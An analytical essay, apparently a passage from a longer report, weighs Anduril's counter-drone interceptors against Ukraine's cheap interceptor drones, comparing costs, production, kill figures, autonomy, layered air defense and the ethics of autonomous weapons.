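In August 2025 an Anvil crashed during a test in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) brought the accident to wide attention that November, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarized the findings. Two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, and an Anduril rocket motor exploded in a 2026 test, according to The Next Web (2026).

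The Journal took its headline from Anduril's reply. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote on its blog, arguing that failures are a necessary part of development. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that more than 200 engineers conduct thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that Anduril considered the reported incidents a small and unrepresentative sample. The company also suspected competitors of supplying the stories. Brian Schimpf, its chief executive, told Semafor that established contractors would "fight dirty" (Albergotti, 2025, *Anduril CEO*). He may be right about their motives, but those motives don't affect whether the tests failed.

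Luckey was more combative. "We aren't going to slow down," he wrote on X, as The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reported. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), he argued that a small fire is to be expected when "violently blasting lithium powered drones out of the sky". He added that the Marine Corps' Camp Pendleton in California has more than 200 range fires a year with fully mature weapons, and that the Oregon fire covered just 0.0002% of the test site.

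That percentage is hard to believe. If 22 acres were 0.0002% of the site, the site would cover 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon. Luckey may have been counting the airspace set aside for drone tests, or he may have misstated a fraction as a percentage. A fraction of 0.0002 would imply a site of 110,000 acres, which is more plausible. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is fairer, but it requires the number of shots fired at each place, which Luckey did not provide.

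The general defense is reasonable, since a company that tests often will have accidents. It is hard to judge Anvil's reliability from one fire, or from thousands of tests across all of Anduril's products. A record of Anvil's own hits, misses and crashes would help, but Anduril has not published one. By 2025, Anduril had already been shipping versions of Anvil for six years.

The fire matters more for where Anvil can be used than for whether it works. Anduril sells the weapon as a "low-collateral" way to protect bases inside the United States, where stray bullets and missiles would endanger people nearby. A battery-powered drone that crashes in dry grass is also a hazard, though a much smaller one than a missile. Commanders would need to plan for this risk, which they could manage by keeping firefighters nearby or relying on jamming in the dry season.

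### What customers have agreed to buy

The largest figure reported for Anduril in 2026 is the $20 billion that a military deal "could reach", according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026). The deal is with the Army and runs for up to ten years. This figure, too, is a ceiling, and the first order was for $87 million of Lattice software, according to Robotics Press' *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*, a weak source. If that is right, the first order used less than half of one percent of the total and included no interceptors.

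Earlier, in October 2025, the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had also chosen Anduril's software as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, which directs weapons at targets. Ames (2025) wrote in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* that the competition had tested the candidates in a realistic operational environment. The Army probably values Anduril mainly for connecting sensors and weapons, as Special Operations Command did in 2022. That supports Luckey's emphasis on automation but does not settle which interceptor the software should launch.

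The Pentagon is also still looking for new interceptors. DIU gave Anduril and Zone 5 more money to refine their prototypes after successful flight demonstrations, and planned a live-fire test for summer 2026.

A possible sale to Kuwait would be a much better sign of demand for the interceptors themselves. On June 5, 2026, the State Department announced its approval of a package worth an estimated $1.98 billion, nearly eight times the value of the Pentagon's 2024 order for Roadrunners and jammers. Binnie reported in *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* that the package includes Roadrunner-M and Anvil, along with Pulsar jammers, Sentry towers, Lattice and a mobile command center. Kuwait is close to Iran and clearly needs to stop Shaheds.

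Approval permits the sale but does not oblige Kuwait to buy, and the final price can be lower than the estimate. The June announcement therefore showed that Kuwait was a serious prospective buyer, but not that it had signed an order or received a delivery. Even if the sale went through, the total price would not show how much Kuwait was paying for Roadrunner, because the package, like the Pentagon's 2024 order, includes other products.

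### Steelfin and the limits of Roadrunner

On October 12, 2026, Anduril unveiled Steelfin, a family of surface-to-air missiles. *Anduril unveils Steelfin surface-to-air interceptor family* (Singsit, 2026) describes it as a proposal for stopping threats ranging from drones and cruise missiles to ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Each missile has two stages, which Anduril can swap to suit different targets, according to *Anduril interceptor adapts to emerging threats via swappable stages* (Szondy, 2026). Anduril hopes that sharing components across the family will let it produce the missiles in large numbers (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Family Of Modular Surface-To-Air Missiles*).

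Steelfin partly fills a gap left by Roadrunner, which flies below the speed of sound and is very unlikely to stop a ballistic missile. In Defense News' *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says* (2026), Brian Moran, Anduril's vice president for Europe, described Steelfin as an affordable complement to Patriot. He spoke as wars in Ukraine and the Gulf were straining supplies of interceptor missiles.

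The lower end of Steelfin's range is more awkward for Roadrunner, which is also designed to intercept drones and cruise missiles. Anduril also supplies the rocket motor for a Boeing interceptor that advanced in an Army competition in September 2026. Boeing (2026) presents that missile as an affordable defense against cruise missiles and drones. Such a missile reaches its target sooner than a subsonic jet like Roadrunner but can't be reused. Anduril is evidently not relying on reusable interceptors alone, even against the threats it designed Roadrunner to stop.

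Anduril aims to sell Steelfin for a fraction of the price of other interceptors, according to Stassis (2026), in *Anduril reveals family of surface-to-air interceptor missiles*. The company does not plan to begin flight tests until 2027, so both the price and the performance are still goals. If Steelfin does turn out to be cheap, it will weaken the cost argument against missiles, and Roadrunner's remaining advantage will be that a crew can launch it before being sure of the target.

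## Ukraine's cheap interceptors and the critics of Luckey's case (2025–2026)

Ukraine has tested cheap interceptor drones on a far larger scale than Anduril has. It had too few missiles to stop Russia's mass raids, so Ukrainian companies began mass-producing interceptors for a few thousand dollars each. On June 8, 2026, Luckey wrote that Ukraine "has done extraordinary things" and was making tens of thousands of interceptors a month, Defence Blog reported.

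The praise was deserved but awkward for Anduril. Ukraine provides the best evidence so far that cheap interceptors can stop mass raids, but its interceptors cost about a hundredth as much as a Roadrunner, and human pilots seem to fly most of them.

### Prices, output and kills

Reported prices for Ukraine's interceptors run from about $1,000 to $3,500. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* gives the lowest price, for some small models. The Sting, the leading model in early 2026, costs about $2,000 according to DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, and $2,500 according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026). Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, put the P1-Sun's price at roughly $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). The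 startup MaXon Systems makes the $3,500 model, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026).

Most of these figures come from sellers and officials, but they would have to be very wrong to change the result. Estimates of the Shahed's price go as low as $20,000, the bottom of the range in *Iran has Trump caught on the same math that Ukraine is using* (Brynildson, 2026). Even if a Shahed costs that little, the MaXon interceptor costs less than a fifth as much.

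Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day by early 2026, according to Just Security. In May, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government's defense technology cluster, Brave1, told TWZ that the companies could make more than 2,000 a day. At that rate, Ukraine would need six hours to match the Pentagon's 2024 order for 500 Roadrunners and fifty days to match the 100,000 that Luckey imagined.

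The number of kills is less certain. Hvozdiar said that P1-Suns alone had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that all Ukrainian interceptors together had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. That total is a minimum, and the two figures may cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. But if the total was close to 3,500, the P1-Sun's share looks too high, because the Sting was also destroying Shaheds in large numbers.

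Estimates of the interceptors' share of kills differ too. DroneXL credits them with 70% of the 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed in January, or about 1,200. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026) puts their share at nearly one-third of all the "aerial threats" Ukraine stopped, a broader category that may include missiles. All these numbers come from Ukraine, which has an interest in promoting its weapons. Still, even the lowest would mean that interceptor drones became a major part of the country's air defense within about a year.

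The American-built Merops has also done well in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have used it since mid-2024. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded the company that makes it. A pilot guides the interceptor to within sight of the target, and it then attacks by itself. DroneXL reports that Merops has a 95% hit rate but costs far more than the Sting. The US later sent it to the Middle East to protect American forces from Iranian drones. Merops therefore has the public combat record that Anvil and Roadrunner lack. Hrytseniuk credits much of its performance to the Ukrainian soldiers and experts who helped improve it.

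### The comparison with Roadrunner

The table below uses a price of $200,000 per Roadrunner, in line with Luckey's estimate. The assumed hit rates favor the Roadrunner, at 100% compared with 50% for the Ukrainian interceptors.

| Interceptor | Price | Top speed | Cost of stopping 100 Shaheds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | $2,500 | about 300 km/h | $500,000 |
| P1-Sun | $3,000 | about 350 km/h | $600,000 |
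| MaXon | $3,500 | 300 km/h | $700,000 |
| Roadrunner-M | $200,000 | high subsonic | $20 million |

The Sting would have to miss almost 99 times out of 100 before a kill cost as much as one Roadrunner. Against a $40,000 Shahed, the defender spends $200,000 on a Roadrunner or $5,000 on two Stings, so the Sting makes the defense cost less than the attack.

Even though Roadrunner can be reused, it is cheaper per launch than a $2,500 Sting only if fewer than about one launch in 400 ends in a strike, assuming a flight that ends in a landing costs $2,000. A crew can just as affordably launch a disposable interceptor early to look at a doubtful contact.

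However, Roadrunner can do more than these drones. MaXon's interceptor carries a one-kilogram warhead and works within 30 kilometers of its launch site. Anduril designed Roadrunner to catch cruise missiles and aircraft, which a 300 km/h drone can't chase down. One Roadrunner site might also protect an area that would otherwise need several crews. The table also leaves out radars, training and pay, which make up a larger share of the total cost when the interceptor is so cheap. Against ordinary Shaheds, these factors probably don't offset Roadrunner's higher price.

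### How much autonomy the success needed

Luckey argues that weapons should be autonomous as well as cheap, so that a few people can manage many of them. Ukraine's experience supports the argument for cheap weapons much more clearly than the one for autonomy, because its defense has used a great many people.

Brett Velicovich, president of the American drone company Powerus, said that "most of the interceptors, believe it or not, are manually controlled" (Terrill, 2026, *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*). He said that the United States had sent Ukrainian interceptors to the Middle East expecting them to solve its problem, but that other countries lack Ukraine's brigades of experienced pilots. Velicovich was unveiling a fully autonomous rival, so he had reason to stress the drawbacks of manual control. But the shortage of pilots seems real, since even Ukraine has been training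 civilians to fly interceptors, including a neurologist and a graphic designer.

In March 2026 a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds with Sting interceptors in one engagement, which Just Security describes as a Ukrainian record. Pilots can fly interceptors from very far away, so one skilled crew can defend different regions on different nights. This eases the shortage of skilled pilots without any automation.

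Hrytseniuk gives the strongest testimony for more autonomy. He told TWZ that Ukraine mostly keeps a human on the loop, able to cancel a strike, because waiting for a human decision takes too long. He said the rate of successful hits was "much higher" that way than with a human in the loop, but gave no numbers. His account also seems to conflict with Velicovich's, since a pilot who steers the drone into its target is fully in the loop. Hrytseniuk may have meant the last seconds of an attack, when software on some models takes over the steering. If so, he was comparing ways of finishing an interception that a pilot had already set up.

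MaXon's interceptor automates much more. In trials, the company found that piloted interceptors did much worse in bad weather, and that a crew flying by video could attack only one Shahed at a time when several arrived together. One button press sends MaXon's drone to a set altitude, where it waits. The operator picks a target from a radar display and presses Start. The drone then flies to the target and finds, tracks and hits it without satellite navigation.

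Defence Blog reported that a combat test in the Kharkiv region produced "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making only small corrections. The figure's exact meaning is unclear, but it isn't a hit rate. Ukraine's defense minister had said the technology automated 95% of the interception cycle, which describes the share of the work that software does. MaXon claimed only "several" confirmed kills, so the sample is small. The operator still chooses each target and orders the attack, so the system has a human in the loop by the usual definition.

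The evidence suggests that autonomy helps most with flying and aiming, where people are slow and hard to train. Removing the human decision to attack may also help, but the only support for this is a statement from Hrytseniuk, who gave no figures. MaXon hopes to let one operator run several distant launch sites, which is close to Luckey's vision, but this was still a plan as of June 2026.

### Jet-powered Shaheds

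Russia responded to the cheap interceptors by making its drones faster. The original Shahed flew at about 185 km/h. Vivdych's *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now* (2026) reports that jet-powered versions were approaching 600 km/h by October 2026. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reports that the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 km/h. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 jet drones launched in June and 1,500 in July, and find that the share of drones Ukraine stopped began to fall in June.

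The defense has since partly recovered. By early October, Ukraine was shooting down about 55% of the jets, according to *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026). In one week in late November, it shot down 77% of them, compared with 91% of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jets still got through that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones. These figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets that week.

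To achieve this, Ukraine used fighter aircraft, gun turrets and, experimentally, a laser alongside its interceptor drones, as Katola (2026) describes in *From laser to F-16 cannon*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* reports that F-16s can catch the fastest drones, but that many of the jets are out of service awaiting repairs. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* that one Ukrainian lawmaker wants missiles as well as interceptors to counter the newest Russian drone, which might reach 1,000 km/h.

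The jets are the best argument yet for something like Roadrunner, which should be fast enough to catch most of them. Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that they threaten the cheap part of Ukraine's defense, which makes the rest affordable. Ukrainian manufacturers are now developing jet engines, and their interceptors will presumably become more expensive. A $200,000 interceptor is much easier to justify when the alternative is a missile or a fighter sortie than when it is a Sting.

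Faster drones also strengthen Luckey's argument for autonomy, because they leave a ground crew very little time to act. According to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, they can cut the time a crew has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

But a high rated speed doesn't guarantee that an interceptor can catch jet drones. *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that eight Ukrainian companies said in the winter of 2025–2026 that their interceptors were ready for jet drones, and combat proved them wrong. Anduril has published no combat results for Roadrunner against such targets, so buyers should treat its assurances with similar caution. Roadrunner also may not stay fast enough for long. Raytheon developed a new version of the competing Coyote interceptor,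 with a rocket in place of the jet engine, because attack drones had improved, according to *New Coyote Anti-Drone Interceptor Swaps Jet Engine For Rocket Power* (Trevithick, 2026).

Russia has also found ways to confuse targeting software. When its operators realized that Merops attacked from below, they flew their Shaheds lower. They then added random turns every few minutes to disrupt the interceptor's guidance, and by February 2026 they were experimenting with swarm tactics that existing algorithms could not handle, DroneXL reported. Human pilots don't all make the same mistake, but if every interceptor runs the same software, an enemy that finds one weakness can exploit it against all of them until the manufacturer fixes it. Buyers therefore need frequent updates, and need to know how quickly the manufacturer can deliver them.

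### Tactics, strategy and layers

The sharpest strategic criticism of Luckey came from Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), a pseudonymous writer on military history, in *The Drone and AI Delusion*. Responding to a speech Luckey gave in Taiwan, the writer accused technologists of mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation". The writer argued that militaries win through training, logistics, doctrine and political will, and that new weapons matter only when an institution can use them. The writer also blamed America's shortage of weapons more on a lack of money than of imagination. The Pentagon spent only about 20% of its 2024 budget on new equipment.

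Ukraine's experience mostly supports this. Its interceptors worked because the country also had trained pilots, a sensor network, and engineers who could rework a design within weeks of feedback from the front. The advantage was also temporary, since jets began to erode it within months. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had similarly concluded in 2024 that drones' effect on the war in Ukraine was evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

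The criticism weakens Luckey's argument about air defense less, because that argument doesn't depend on drones transforming war, and a military with excellent doctrine can still run out of missiles. By August 1, 2026, the United States had used roughly two-thirds of its stock of certain missile-defense interceptors in the war with Iran, according to Congressional Budget Office analysis that Terrill cites. It presumably fired some of them at ballistic missiles, which no cheap drone could have stopped. Still, Luckey and his colleagues had warned of this shortage.

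Secretary of Defense Rock also dismissed Roadrunner as a sleeker Coyote with marginal improvements. This is half right, because Roadrunner's ability to land is an advantage on a night of false alarms but not in a mass raid.

A different challenge comes from Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a CNAS study that found no single weapon able to defeat all drones. They recommend several layers of defense, because each weapon fails in different conditions:

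- Guns are cheap and fire quickly, but their range is short.
- Jammers work well on piloted drones but less well on drones that steer themselves.
- Lasers need no ammunition but engage only one target at a time.
- High-power microwaves appear to be the only weapon that can disable a large swarm of small drones at once. They reach only a few kilometers and can damage friendly electronics.
- Interceptor drones can wait in the air for an attack, but they have to be faster than their targets.

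They also want nets, shelters and decoys for the drones that get through.

The study treats interceptor drones as more expensive than simple rockets, which it prices at under $20,000. That fits Roadrunner and Coyote but not Ukraine's Sting, so this part of the analysis is out of date. The case for layered defense has held up better, as the fight against the jets shows. Hrytseniuk also supports layered defense. He thinks the United States and its allies need at least ten types of interceptor and says drones will never replace Patriot.

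Luckey does not really dispute this, and Anduril sells several of the layers itself. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend AI-enabled command systems, which is roughly what Lattice is. Their study is evidence against spending the whole budget on one kind of interceptor, and against Luckey's early remark that jammers and similar systems were a waste of time. They also warn that the Pentagon becomes overconfident because it tests counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic targets, which is a good reason to discount successful demonstrations by any company, including Anduril.

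Luckey stands to gain if governments accept his argument. Defence Blog put Anduril's value at more than $28 billion in June 2026. This financial interest is a reason to check his figures, and it may explain why he talks more about the price of a Patriot than the price of a Sting, but it does not make him wrong. Nearly everyone in this debate has something to sell, including Velicovich and the Ukrainian officials who promote their country's exports. The argument about missile costs also does not depend on Luckey, since Brynildson, a former Air Force officer who now teaches law, reaches much the same conclusion.

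### Smart weapons and dumb weapons

CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* reports that the UN secretary-general has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Campaigners against "killer robots" object to machines deciding whom to kill. After years of UN talks in Geneva, governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but there is still no binding treaty.

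In reply, Luckey told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene. He also argued that less intelligent weapons are worse, since there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor.

Luckey's land mine comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a weapon becomes less acceptable whenever it gains a sensor, but that position is easy to rebut. The alternative to an autonomous interceptor is usually the same interceptor with a person approving each strike, and Anduril has demonstrated Anvil and Roadrunner that way. Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons leaves out this option, which many critics would prefer.

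The kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time and information to use it. An operator watching one interceptor approach one drone may well notice a mistake, but probably won't when watching thirty interceptors. The switch also needs a working radio link, which an enemy may be jamming. Formal approval has a similar weakness, because an operator who must approve dozens of targets in a few minutes will tend to accept whatever the software recommends.

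The objection is much weaker for counter-drone weapons than for weapons aimed at people. Nobody is aboard a Shahed, and if it isn't stopped, it may kill the people it was sent to hit. If the software correctly identifies an attacking drone, it is hard to see what moral purpose a delay serves.

The danger is misidentifying a target. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe telling friend from foe as a crucial step in any engagement, and fog, rain and clouds interfere with the cameras that help most. People also make these errors, so a human decision is not automatically safer. Comparing the software's error rate with that of a hurried operator would settle the matter, but neither Anduril nor its customers have published such a comparison.

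Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to this risk, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. A fast-moving object over Kyiv at night is very unlikely to be an airliner, but over the Gulf or an American base it could be an airliner or a medical helicopter. Even if a human on the loop gets better results in Ukraine, the same arrangement might not be safe in busy skies. Commanders could reduce the risk by allowing automatic attacks only in closed airspace, or only against objects whose size and flight path rule out a crewed aircraft.

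Falling debris can hurt people even when the drone is correctly identified. In March 2026, debris from an intercepted drone started a fire in the oil zone at Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates, according to a photo caption that FPRI published. Missiles and guns cause the same problem, so this is not an objection to autonomy itself. But someone has to decide where interceptions may take place, because software designed only to maximize the chance of a hit could intercept a drone above a crowded street.

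Luckey has weakened his best defense by advertising Roadrunner against full-size crewed aircraft as well as drones. Crewed aircraft have people in them, so the objection applies in full. Requiring a person's approval would also be much less of a burden against crewed aircraft, since they seldom arrive by the hundred.
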